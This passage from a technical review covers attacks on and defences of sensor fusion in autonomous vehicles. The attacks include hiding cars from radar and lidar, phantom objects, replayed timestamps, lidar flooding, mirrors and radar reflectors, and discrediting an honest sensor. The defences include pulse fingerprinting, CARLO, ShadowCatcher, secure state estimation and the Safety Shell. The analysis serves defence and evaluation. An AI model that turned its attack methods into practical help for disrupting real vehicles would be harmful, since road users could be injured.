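Tracking software may ignore occasional detections of a car that an attack has hidden. Apollo and similar systems filter out false alarms by accepting an object only after several detections within a short time. Suppose a tracker needs at least three detections in five frames, and the hidden car has a 10% chance of being detected in each frame, independently of the others. The tracker would then accept the car in fewer than 1% of five-frame windows.

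The researchers tested for collisions by feeding the detection results into Apollo's planning software, not by staging a crash. Under the software's plan, the vehicle stopped 8 m short of the parked car without the attack but hit it in both test scenes with the attack. The 351 frames come from repeated approaches in only two places, so they are far from 351 independent trials. The researchers also knew the detection software completely, because they had built it from the kinds of detector used in open platforms.

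The attack does not require drones. In another test on the same car, the researchers disguised the boards as advertising on the parked vehicle, and each of the three sensors detected the vehicle in at most 6% of frames.

They also compared designs on 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar. Their boards hid the car in 94% of scenes, but in only 1% when placed at random, so the attack depends on careful preparation. An earlier 3D-printed object, designed for a car's roof, reduced the camera's detections to 1% and the lidar's to 51%. It never succeeded against the three-sensor system, because the radar still detected every car. Adding a sensor that works on a different physical principle can therefore defeat an attack that wasn't designed to fool it, at least until someone redesigns the attack.

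### Phantoms inserted into recorded data

Khan and Hasan studied the opposite goal, making a phantom object appear in both the camera and lidar data. Their imagined attacker projects an infrared image for the camera and injects a false signal into the lidar, so that both sensors show the object in the same place. They simulated the result, without building either device, by copying cars and pedestrians from some KITTI scenes into others. They added pixels to the image and matching points to the lidar data, 20 to 40 m ahead of the vehicle carrying the sensors.

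The detector reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%) in the right place and with the right label. It found 88% of the phantom cars and 83% of the phantom pedestrians. In an example from the earlier review, it gave a phantom pedestrian a higher confidence score (0.74) than a real car in the same scene (0.43).

The 85.5% figure is weaker evidence about fusion than it seems. The inserted objects looked and were shaped like real ones, so a good detector should find most of them, as it does real pedestrians. The detector was PointPillars, which was designed for lidar data. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches image features to the lidar points, but they report no test in which they inserted only the lidar points, only the image, or both in different places. If the lidar points alone had produced 85%, the agreement between the sensors would have added almost nothing.

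The experiment supports the claim that this detector would usually accept false data if an attacker could make it realistic in both sensors. Khan and colleagues state this condition and list reasons it is hard to meet. Projected light weakens and blurs with distance and competes with sunlight. Filters in car cameras block most infrared, and too much light saturates the sensor and ruins the pattern. A false lidar return has to arrive at exactly the right moment to appear at the right distance.

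The two false signals also have to arrive within a short time of each other, which the researchers estimate at between 10 and 50 ms. A car at 100 km/h moves 1.4 m in 50 ms, so the attacker would have to keep correcting both signals as the car approached. Each KITTI scene captures a single moment, so the test leaves out this difficulty.

### Old data with a new timestamp

Fusion software pairs a camera image with a lidar scan by comparing their timestamps. An attacker who can put a current timestamp on a genuine old scan doesn't have to falsify any measurements. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, call this attack DejaVu.

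They identify three assumptions that such an attack can break. The first is that the shared clock can be trusted, although the protocol that synchronises a car's computers doesn't by itself verify who is sending the time. The second is that each sensor's computer records the true time on its data. The third is that a message labelled as coming from the lidar really does, which ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, does not check by default.

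The researchers delayed data from recorded drives and measured how well two detectors still found cars. The scores are mean average precision out of 100, after a one-frame delay.

| Delayed stream | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| camera | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| lidar | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| camera and lidar | 9.7 | 9.6 |

MVXNet's score depends entirely on the lidar. In one example, an old lidar scan contained a pedestrian who was no longer in the current camera image, and the network still reported the pedestrian. An attacker would therefore choose to delay the lidar stream.

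Some of the loss comes from the data being late and has little to do with sensor conflict. KITTI's lidar scans about ten times a second, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. If a detection counts only when it overlaps the true position by 70% (an illustrative threshold), a box for a car 4 m long can be at most 0.7 m out along its length. Even a perfect detector would fail that test for most parked cars if it worked from a scan one frame old, because the car carrying the lidar would have moved 1.4 m since the scan. The attack can still do harm, since at 100 km/h the same delay causes an error of 2.8 m, more than the whole margin in the running example.

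BEVFusion's figures may be less reliable, because its score is almost the same with a delay of one frame as with a delay of five. Objects should be much farther from their old positions after five frames, so the similar scores may result from how the researchers applied the delay.

A network that tracks cars from frame to frame had the opposite weakness. With the camera three frames late, its tracking accuracy fell from 82.1 to 22.1 out of 100, and it confused one car with another 78 times instead of 10. Delaying only the lidar, even by five frames, lowered accuracy by less than two points. When both streams were five frames late, accuracy was still 80.9, so the mismatch between the streams caused the large drop. This also suggests the score doesn't penalise a delay shared by both streams. At 100 km/h, a car relying on data five frames old would be 14 m from its estimated position.

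If a system combines the two networks, an attacker could therefore use the lidar to corrupt detection or the camera to corrupt tracking.

Shahriar and colleagues tested the attack on a network of three small computers linked by automotive Ethernet, which replayed recorded data at one frame per second. False timestamps made the software pair images with the wrong scans. They then attacked Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run, the simulated car failed to react to an oncoming lorry and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. In a third, it lost track of its position and hit a kerb.

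They have not tried the attack on a physical vehicle. It requires access to the car's internal network and detailed knowledge of its layout, and normal variation in network delays would make the timing less precise. Someone with that access might have simpler ways to cause a crash. But old data are realistic in every respect except their age, so a check that looks only for implausible objects would pass them.

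### Stopping a vehicle by provoking a conflict

Stopping whenever the sensors seriously disagree protects a vehicle against many of these attacks, but it also makes the vehicle easy to stop. An attacker who wants it to stop needs to disturb only one sensor under every voting rule in the earlier table, and the false reading doesn't have to be believable.

When Shen, Luo and colleagues attacked a car's lane detection, the lane check LD³ stopped the car safely, but that stop would still serve an attacker who wanted to block the road.

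Other evidence is less direct. Three of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed use denial of service, which means overloading a sensor or slowing the software that processes its data. The review describes the results as hidden, false or wrongly labelled objects, not precautionary stops. The phantom braking in the Autoware simulation doesn't count either, because the car braked for an object that its software still registered after it was gone, and the software had not detected any conflict.

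The harm from a provoked stop depends on the road. Suppose the car in the running example brakes at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h, and a driver one second behind reacts after 1.5 s and brakes equally hard. The second car would hit the first at a relative speed of about 32 km/h. On a quiet street at 30 km/h, the same attack would mostly cause delay, although an attacker could repeat it against many vehicles.

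Repeated attacks might also lead a fleet operator to raise the threshold for a conflict after weeks of unexplained stops, just as some pilots switch off false terrain warnings. The weaker check would then make it easier for an attacker to hide an object.

### From the laboratory to the road

Few published studies examine attacks on fusion itself. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 41 involve manipulating a sensor's raw input, seven involve attacks on the processing and six involve attacks at the fusion stage, with some studies in more than one group. Seven studies test attacks on systems with several sensors, and in several of those only one sensor is manipulated.

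Only 15 of the 48 include any real-world testing, and fewer test in varied weather or light. The reviewers attribute this to cost and access. Physical tests need a closed track, safety drivers and an expensive car, and common driving simulators don't model how laser light saturates a camera or how a lidar processes a false pulse. Few research groups combine expertise in optics, radio and machine learning. Companies also rarely let academic researchers access the fusion software in commercial vehicles.

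The reviewers also found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it stops the attack. Claims that fusion protects a vehicle can therefore rest on as little physical evidence as claims that an attacker can defeat fusion.

Of the experiments above, the one by Zhu and colleagues is closest to a real attack because it used a moving car, real sensors and real objects. But the car's top speed was 20 mph, about a third of the speed in the running example. At 100 km/h, the boards would have to hide the parked car from more than 80 m away, and the researchers tested them only up to 30 m. The share of frames with a detection stayed between 7% and 11% across the speeds they tested, so distance is probably a more important unknown than speed.

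Distance and speed matter even more when an attacker has to aim a signal at a moving sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) address this problem for lidar in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*.

None of the four experiments by Cheng, Zhu, Khan and Hasan, and Shahriar and their colleagues attacked a commercial vehicle running its maker's own driving software. Attacks on the radar and lidar signals themselves should carry over better than patterns optimised against one network, because metal deflects radar waves whatever software processes the echo, and a commercial car's lidar also has to accept light from outside. The road patch that crippled two networks had no effect on four others trained for the same task, so an attacker without the maker's weights could not rely on it.

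The layout of the sensors also affects whether an attack succeeds. A board that deflects the signal from one radar may not block another mounted elsewhere on the car, so an attacker would have to hide the object from both. Zhu and colleagues tested one sensor of each kind, so their 90% is probably too high for a vehicle with several. It is hard for outsiders to tell by how much, but the vehicle's maker has the weights and the sensor layout and could repeat the experiment on a closed track.

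## Defending the fusion against manipulated sensors

A defence can alter the signal a sensor emits, check one sensor's data, compare data from several sensors, or be built into the software that fuses the data. Each relies on an assumption about what an attacker can't do. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to target that assumption. If a defence has been tested only against older attacks, its published detection rate may therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

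### Lidar pulses that an attacker has to guess

To place a phantom at a chosen point in a lidar scan, an attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing and when it will fire. Newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, which makes this practically impossible. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine popular lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. According to their project page, *new gen lidar sec*, the assumptions behind earlier spoofing attacks held only for the oldest of the nine.

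Random timing does not stop an attacker who floods the lidar with rapid pulses. The false pulses drown out the real echoes, and objects disappear from the scan. Some lidars therefore also use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, change the interval within each pair at random, and accept only echoes with that interval.

A flood of false pulses can still produce the right interval by chance. Suppose the lidar detects pulses for one microsecond after each shot and accepts a second pulse within a window of 20 ns. If false pulses arrive at random, once per microsecond on average, the expected number of accidental pairs is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 per shot. At ten times that rate, it is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The number grows with the square of the pulse rate, so fingerprinting works against a flood only when the rate is low.

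In their study of attacks on moving cars, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used partial knowledge of the scan timing to raise the pulse rate. On each of three commercial lidars, this adaptive attack removed more than 96% of the points in a region 20° wide and 16° high. Against a car driving at 60 km/h, it succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away. When the researchers attacked a car driven by the Autoware software, the car failed to detect an SUV-sized object in front of it. Makers can't simply add more pulses to the fingerprint, because doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

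Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, vary the strength of the two pulses instead. Their prototype lidar chip is designed to accept a pair only if

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt is the interval between the two pulses, r is the ratio of their strengths, the hats mark measured values, and τ and ε are tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the trip. If a tenth of the accidental pairs in the illustration also had the right ratio, their number would fall from 2 to 0.2 per shot. The cost is range, because the lidar has to detect the weaker pulse too. Echo strength falls with the square of the distance, so a pulse at half strength reaches only about 70% as far.

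In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, the new strength check raised the share of measurements that succeeded during a flood attack from 0% to 73%. Without an attack, all measurements succeeded with or without the check. The result is provisional because the researchers applied the check afterwards, to recordings from two scans at different fixed strengths, and tested the older flood, not the adaptive one.

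When a receiver rejects many pulses from one direction, the software can mark that direction as blind instead of empty and rely on the other sensors there, even if the receiver can't recover the real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to rebuild the scan from the full waveform, which records how the light reaching the receiver changes over time. It uses the waveform because false points look the same as real ones once the lidar has reduced the signal to a point cloud.

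### Radar waveforms, and attackers who return them

An automotive radar calculates an object's distance from the difference in frequency between the signal it sends and the echo it receives. If the signal's frequency rises at a rate S, an error of Δf in that difference shifts the measured distance by cΔf/2S, where c is the speed of light. For example, if S is 10 MHz per microsecond, an error of 1 MHz shifts the distance by 15 m. If the radar starts each sweep at a random frequency, a false echo copied from an earlier sweep therefore appears at a different distance than the attacker intended, or the radar filters it out.

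Random starting phases similarly protect the speed measurement. The radar calculates speed from how the echo's phase changes between sweeps. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) explains that an attacker who doesn't know the starting phases cannot imitate that change.

*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) notes that designers can randomise only the waveform's starting frequency and phase, because the bandwidth determines the radar's resolution and the sweep's duration determines how fresh the measurement is. Moon, Park and Kim (2020), in *BlueFMCW*, describe a radar that hops between frequencies and realigns the phases afterwards to keep its resolution, but they tested it only in simulation. *Who is in Control?* (2020) treats each random sweep as a challenge that a genuine echo must match, and reports that the attacker then had no meaningful effect.

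An attacker who returns the sensor's own signal does not have to guess its pattern. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a powered reflector that slightly alters a radar's signal and sends it back. It worked on commercial radars in moving scenes, at ranges of more than 100 m. Mirrors can do something similar to lidar without any electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors add and remove objects in the lidar's data. Since the returning pulses are the lidar's own, they should carry the right fingerprint.

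A lidar pulse that an attacker records and replays arrives late, so it cannot create a phantom object closer than the attacker. A radar reflector that shifts the signal's frequency can, because the shift changes the object's apparent distance. The size of that change depends on how fast the radar sweeps its frequency. If the radar changed its sweep rate from 10 to 12 MHz per microsecond, a phantom's displacement would drop from 15 m to 12.5 m, while real objects would stay in place. The attacker would have to measure each sweep and correct for the change, but varying the rate would also make the radar's own measurements somewhat less consistent.

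### Does the object block the laser?

A real car blocks the laser beams that hit it, so a lidar records very few points behind it, but a phantom car lets the beams through. CARLO, a defence from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), takes all the points in the cone of space that contains a detected car and computes the share that lies behind the car's box. For illustration, a real car might have 200 points in its box and 10 behind it, a share of about 5%, while a phantom might have 60 in its box and 140 behind it, a share of 70%. CARLO classifies the clear cases this way in about 5 ms and runs a slower check of the empty space inside the box for the rest.

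CARLO cut the success rate of attacks that insert a phantom car 5 to 8 m ahead from more than 95% to about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were phantoms. If each test scene contained one phantom, CARLO also rejected up to five real vehicles in every 1,000 scenes. The study considers these errors harmless because the vehicles were all at least 40 m away, but a car at 100 km/h needs 78 m to stop.

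ShadowCatcher, from Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, examines the empty region behind an object, which they call its shadow. For an object of height h at distance d and a lidar mounted at height H, the shadow has length

l = d · h/(H − h).

For example, if a lidar is 2 m above the road, a car 1.5 m high and 8 m away should cast a 24 m shadow, which is a gap in the lidar points behind the car. Real shadows can contain stray points, so the software gives more weight to points near the object and near the shadow's centre line. The method detected 94% of phantoms, including pedestrians and cyclists, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. If the errors were independent, a scene with ten real objects would produce at least one false alarm about half the time.

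Both teams tested their defences against adaptive attacks. CARLO's designers tried to shrink the phantom's box and failed. Hau and colleagues tried to make real objects look false by adding points to their shadows, and found that this took at least 200 points, the most anyone had managed to inject at the time. They also limited ShadowCatcher's range to 10 m, because farther away a lidar records so few points on the road that an attacker could fake a convincing shadow. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues have since injected more than 1,000 points into the scan of a car moving at 60 km/h. That attack works only on lidars without random timing, but for those, 200 points is no longer the limit on what an attacker can inject.

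Attacks by outside researchers were far more effective. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the defences, because the original code was not available, and tested them with the frustum attack, which places a phantom on the same line of sight as a real car. In one example, 20 false points placed 7 m behind a car produced a detection, although the car had 238 points. Because the real car blocks the beams, the area behind the phantom contains few points, as it would behind a real object.

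| Defence | Frustum attacks that still succeeded | Real objects wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 92–100% | not reported for this test |
| ShadowCatcher | 58–91% | 64–97% |

The ranges cover different detectors. ShadowCatcher's false alarm rate is much higher than the original 6.9%, partly because Hau and colleagues used the true outlines of objects, while a vehicle has only its detector's estimates. A rebuilt defence may also perform worse than the original, but a method that depends on perfect outlines would not work in a car.

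Hallyburton and colleagues also made the CARLO defense reject more than 40% of real cars 50 m away by adding points behind them. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that deletes the object's points instead. It succeeded every time against CARLO, because CARLO checks only objects that have been detected.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes finding hidden objects by looking for gaps in the laser scan that no detected object explains. This should help against patterns and shapes that mislead a detector, since the object still blocks the laser. It would help less against flooding the sensor, which also disturbs the scan of the road surface around the gap.

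### Shape, motion and class over several frames

A camera can show whether a change in distance is plausible, because an object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. Suppose a lidar track moves from 35 m to 45 m while the car stays the same size in the image. The car would have to grow from 1.5 m to 1.9 m tall, which is impossible. If the image measurement has a typical error of 5% and the software tolerates errors up to three times that, a spoofed track can still drift about 5 m undetected (all figures are illustrative).

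This kind of check is needed because an ordinary tracker accepts a phantom that moves smoothly. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter with an innovation gate and moved the false points a little in each frame. In a recorded junction scene, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections within two seconds and predicted a collision about one second later. In a motorway scene, five false detections within one second made the car ahead appear to speed away, although both cars were travelling at the same speed. The radar's Doppler reading would have contradicted that track immediately, so the attacker would have had to spoof the radar too.

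Comparing only where objects appear in the image is not enough. LIFE, a defence that compares camera and lidar data, makes only this comparison, so Hallyburton and colleagues expect it to miss the frustum attack, though they did not test this. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that check consistency between sensors as one of the field's main gaps, so there is little evidence about how often such checks raise false alarms.

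Unusual real objects are one likely source of false alarms. A person pushing a bicycle isn't shaped like a typical pedestrian and moves more slowly than a typical cyclist, so a check that deleted objects whose class and motion didn't match could have deleted the detection of the woman killed in Tempe. When class and motion don't match, it is better to lower confidence in the object's class than in its existence.

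*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a defence that applies the same approach to position, comparing the lidar estimate with the one from inertial sensors. It suppressed the sudden position errors that lidar spoofing caused. Slow errors are harder to detect because the inertial estimate also drifts. According to the study, the detection weights are also difficult to choose when the route is not known in advance.

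### Trust scores, and how to discredit an honest sensor

A system can also remember which sensor has been wrong. A simple trust score T runs from 0 to 1, and the software updates it at every frame:

T ← 0.95 · T + 0.05 · a,

where a is 1 if the sensor agreed with the fused result and 0 if it did not. The software then reduces the weight of a sensor with a low score. This works well for a camera that gradually gets dirty, because its errors persist and the other sensors remain right.

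But the score measures agreement between sensors, so it can fall even when a sensor is correct. Suppose an attacker leaves a harmless metal reflector near the road, which the radar detects and the camera and lidar do not. The radar is correct, but its score drops because the other two sensors disagree with it. Starting from 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 after 12 frames, or 0.4 s at 30 frames a second. A mirror could lower a lidar's score in the same way, since *Seeing is Deceiving* notes that the resulting mismatch looks like ordinary sensor disagreement.

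The attacker benefits later, when there is a real obstacle. In the running example, if the camera is blinded and the software knows it, the radar's likelihood ratio of 90 gives an 8.3% probability of an obstacle and the car brakes. If low trust has reduced that ratio to 5, the probability is 0.5% and the car drives on. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Designers can make it harder for an attacker to lower a working sensor's trust score by counting a whole encounter as one disagreement, rather than one per frame. They can also set a minimum score and wait to update scores until the car is close enough to establish which sensor was right. Each of these measures also slows the system's response to a sensor that really has failed. A failed self-test, such as a camera detecting dirt on its own lens, is a better reason to reduce trust quickly than being outvoted by other sensors.

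### Recovering the truth from corrupted sensors

Secure state estimation looks for the one history of positions and speeds that enough sensors agree on over time. Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi worked out when this is possible. Their model is

x(t + 1) = A · x(t) and y(t) = C · x(t) + e(t),

where x is the vehicle's state, such as position and speed, A describes how it moves, y contains the readings of p sensors, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attacker can choose any values for e, but only in the entries of s sensors.

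*An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (2019) restates the condition for recovering the state of a system without noise when an attacker can corrupt up to s of its p sensors. Recovery is possible if and only if any two different states would produce different readings, at some time, in more than 2s sensors. If two states differed in only 2s sensors, the attacker could alter s of them to match the wrong state. The data would then fit either state equally well, with s corrupted sensors in each case. Because there are only p sensors, 2s must be less than p, which is the same majority limit as in voting.

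The condition also requires that any p − 2s sensors alone be enough to determine the state. With five sensors, two of them corrupted, p − 2s = 1, so each sensor must be able to determine the whole state by itself.

Suppose a car travels along a road at a steady 20 m/s, and five sensors each measure its position once a second. An attacker has manipulated two of them. The other three correctly report 100 m and then 120 m. The software looks for a position and speed that match the readings of at least three sensors. At least one of those three must be unmanipulated, and its two readings are enough to determine both position and speed. The software's answer must therefore be correct, whatever the manipulated sensors report.

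A wheel sensor that measures only speed now replaces one of the uncorrupted sensors. The attacker makes the two corrupted position sensors report 110 m and then 130 m.

| Sensor | Reports | Fits a start at 100 m | Fits a start at 110 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (honest) | 100 m, 120 m | yes | no |
| Position 2 (honest) | 100 m, 120 m | yes | no |
| Wheel speed (honest) | 20 m/s | yes | yes |
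| Position 3 (corrupted) | 110 m, 130 m | no | yes |
| Position 4 (corrupted) | 110 m, 130 m | no | yes |

Each starting state fits the readings of three sensors, so the software can't recover the position, even though most of the sensors haven't been manipulated. The two states differ in the readings of four sensors, and recovery requires them to differ in more than four. The software can still detect that something is wrong, because no state fits all five sensors. A vehicle that only needs to know when to stop could manage with fewer sensors, because detecting an attack requires less than recovering from it.

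Real readings contain noise, so recovery is never exact. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) shows that the error can stay bounded only if the system remains detectable after the removal of any 2s sensors. Roughly, any part of the state that can't be determined from the remaining sensors must decay on its own. A car's position doesn't, so the wheel sensor still fails this weaker test. An attacker can also hide small errors within the normal noise, as with the innovation gate.

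*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that runs Kalman filters on subsets of the sensors and searches for a reliable subset. There are ten subsets of three to try when two of five sensors are corrupted, but 167,960 subsets of 11 when nine of 20 are. The method therefore uses logical reasoning techniques to shorten the search.

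For a car, the harder problem is having enough independent sensors. Five satellite receivers count as only one source if a single spoofer can deceive them all. A car that combines one satellite receiver with lidar matching and a camera's view of the lane has at most three sources of sideways position, and it can recover from one corrupted source if each of the others is good enough on its own.

### Training and proofs for the network

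Adversarial training adds examples of an attack to a network's training data. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* tested this on two lidar detectors by adding two phantom cars of 60 points to each training scene. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other. Detection of real cars in the hardest category, which includes heavily hidden ones, worsened by more than 10%. The networks seem to have learned to treat sparse groups of points in general as less likely to be cars, and a partly hidden car is also a sparse group of points. These detectors used only lidar, and a fusion network might do better if camera data helped it distinguish phantom cars from partly hidden real ones.

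A certified bound is a proof that a network's answer holds for every disturbance within a stated range, so no adaptive attack can succeed inside that range. One simple method is to test many closely spaced disturbances and prove a limit on how much the output can change between them. For example, suppose a detector's confidence is at least 0.80 at every tenth of a degree of rotation and cannot change by more than 0.5 per degree. Every angle in the tested range is within 0.05° of a tested angle, so the confidence is always at least 0.775.

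*COMMIT* (2024) provides such guarantees for camera-lidar fusion when a vehicle ahead is rotated or shifted. It guarantees that the system detects the vehicle with at least a given confidence, and that the detected box overlaps the true one by at least a given amount. The amount of overlap matters for braking because a guaranteed overlap of 0.5 would still allow the box of a 4.5 m car to be 1.5 m too far away, which is most of the margin in the running example.

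The certificates here cover disturbances measured as an angle or a distance. Phantom lidar points and printed patches are different kinds of disturbance, so even a certificate for a wide range of rotations does not cover the frustum attack or the patch that crippled two networks in the previous section.

### Matching defences to attacks

Several of these defences can run together, and pairing them helps most when they miss different attacks. For example, a fingerprint stops most injected lidar points but not a phantom object created by a mirror, which a comparison with the radar's Doppler reading might reveal. Detecting an old scan with a new timestamp requires comparing it with another sensor's data or with the vehicle's own motion.

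| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random lidar timing | phantoms at chosen points | floods, mirrors |
| Fingerprint by pulse interval | slow floods | adaptive flood removed over 96% of points |
| Fingerprint by interval and strength | floods | 27% of points lost; adaptive flood not tested |
| Random radar sweeps | false echoes from a transmitter | reflectors that return the radar's signal |
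| CARLO and ShadowCatcher | nearby phantoms on open road | frustum attack; rejection of real objects |
| Search for unexplained gaps | objects hidden from the detector | floods; distant objects with few points |
| Size and speed compared across sensors | phantoms that drift away from a real object | small drifts; attacks on every sensor at once |
| Trust scores | a sensor that is repeatedly wrong | harmless objects that discredit an honest sensor |
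| Secure state estimation | any false data from a minority of sensors | sensors that measure only part of the state |
| Adversarial training | attacks similar to the training examples | small gains; worse detection of hidden cars |
| Certified bounds | rotation and shifting within a proven range | injected points, patches, larger disturbances |

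## Deciding what the vehicle does while the conflict lasts

A defence can detect that two sensors disagree without establishing which one is right, and the vehicle is still moving in the meantime. The vehicle can carry on, slow down and gather evidence, brake hard, hand control to a person, or go to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state used when it cannot continue safely.

Carrying on is reasonable while the probability of an obstacle stays below the braking threshold, but dangerous if that probability comes from a wrong prior. Slowing down requires some distance and a chance of getting better evidence, which a mud-covered camera won't provide. Braking hard requires little more than working brakes, but the driver behind may not stop in time. A handover requires a person who is awake, watching the road and able to understand the situation quickly. To reach a minimal risk condition,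 the vehicle needs a safe place to stop and enough working sensors to get there.

### Two seconds of gentle braking

As an illustration, suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h when its radar reports a stationary object 150 m ahead but its camera shows open road. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 78 m to stop.

If the car holds its speed for two seconds, it covers 55.6 m and has 94.4 m left. That is 16 m more than it needs to stop, so it must begin full braking within about 0.6 s of that point.

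If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for those two seconds, it covers 51.6 m and slows to 86 km/h. It then needs 59 m to stop and has 98.4 m left, so at this speed it can wait another 1.7 s before full braking must begin. Most of the gain comes from the lower speed, which shortens the stopping distance by 19 m, while the car is only 4 m farther from the object than it would otherwise be.

The car could brake gently for a total of 5.1 s before it had to brake fully, compared with 2.6 s if it held a constant speed. Gentle braking could not replace full braking, because stopping from 100 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 193 m.

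The extra time helps only if the evidence improves. A van looks about one and a half times as large in the camera image at 98 m as at 150 m, so the camera may now detect it. If the radar is picking up a sign gantry, another two seconds of the same return add little information.

Slowing down gently also leaves more room for the driver behind than a hard stop does. If that driver is one second behind, reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes equally gently, the gap shrinks from 28 m to 22 m. In the earlier example of a provoked hard stop, a driver with the same gap and reaction time hit the car in front.

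Because gentle slowing does little harm, it is worthwhile at a much lower probability than hard braking. Suppose, as before, that a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless hard stop, and that a needless slowdown is a twentieth as bad as that stop. If slowing down prevents half the harm of a miss, it is worthwhile above 0.05/50, or 0.1%. The running example's probability of 0.46% therefore justifies slowing down but not hard braking. With the error rates used there, the car would slow down on about one stretch of road in a hundred, which passengers would notice.

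### Checking a path before the car follows it

Some designs separate the software that plans a path from a checker that can veto it. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveys several of these. In the simplest, the checker tests the path against the same model of the surroundings that the planner used. Such a checker can catch a bad plan but not a missed object, because a path through an undetected pedestrian appears clear in the shared model.

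A checker with its own model of the surroundings can catch both. In many designs, the car's only alternative after a veto is an emergency stop. In those designs, a phantom object in the checker's model can stop the car even when the main system is right. Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule instead switches to a third system after a veto. Some checkers also compare their model with the main system's, which can reveal a problem before it becomes dangerous but triggers stops over harmless differences.

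Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as independent and AI-based. The layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path violates either or risks a collision. Waymo says the layer is essential for driverless operation at scale but gives no figures for how often it intervenes or is wrong, so outsiders can't judge how much safety it adds.

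A checker can also learn which sensor readings lead to danger. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. They computed the positions from which the controller would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway, and used the images from those positions to train a failure detector. When the detector recognises such an image, it triggers a fallback controller.

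This approach ignores perception errors that would not take the aircraft off the runway. The researchers report that it outperformed detectors based on the size of the perception error or on the network's uncertainty. They also prove a bound on how many failures the detector misses, but bounds of this type assume that new images resemble those used to calibrate the detector, which may not be true of spoofed images.

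### Faults injected into the Safety Shell

Many dangerous conflicts occur when nothing has broken. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of supervised test drives in which 69% of disengagements came from a function's limitations in particular circumstances and 14% from faults. A self-test for broken parts would miss most of the disengagements caused by those limitations.

Their proposed design, the Safety Shell, runs two or more complete driving systems, called channels, each with its own model of the surroundings and its own planner. Software called the arbiter checks every channel's path against every channel's model. For each future moment on a path, it calculates the risk

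R = Σ P · S,

where P is the probability of a harmful event, such as a collision, and S is its severity. If R exceeds a set limit, the arbiter calculates how long the car can stay on that path before an emergency manoeuvre must begin. The researchers call this the last safe intervention time. For the car approaching an object 150 m away, it was 2.6 s at first and 0.6 s after two seconds at constant speed.

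The arbiter waits after the first sign of risk before switching channels. In the experiments, a path with at least 1.9 s left counted as safe. The arbiter could switch from the first channel to the second once 1.5 s remained, or to the third once 1.0 s remained, provided the new channel's path was safe. If it found no safe alternative, it started emergency braking at 0.4 s.

In one simulated run, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second predicted the pedestrian would step in front of the car. With 1.6 s left, the arbiter kept the first channel, in case the next reading resolved the conflict. A tenth of a second later, it switched to the second channel, and the car continued safely.

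The researchers compared the Safety Shell with four other designs at speeds of 29 to 90 km/h. They made one or two channels miss a real object. In a separate test, they made the second channel report a phantom pedestrian in the lane. In the table, "finished" means the car reached its goal within a reasonable time.

| Design | One channel misses an object: collisions / finished | Two channels miss it: collisions / finished | Phantom in lane: finished / peak braking |
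|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel, no checker | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | not applicable |
| One checker, emergency stop | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 8 m/s² |
| One checker, planner avoids objects in either model | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.6 m/s² |
| Two checkers that limit speed and steering | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.2 m/s² |
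| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0.2 m/s² |

When only one channel missed the object, every design with a checker prevented all collisions, but the one with two checkers let the car finish its journey in only half of these runs. It had no second planner to find a way around a pedestrian who stayed in the lane.

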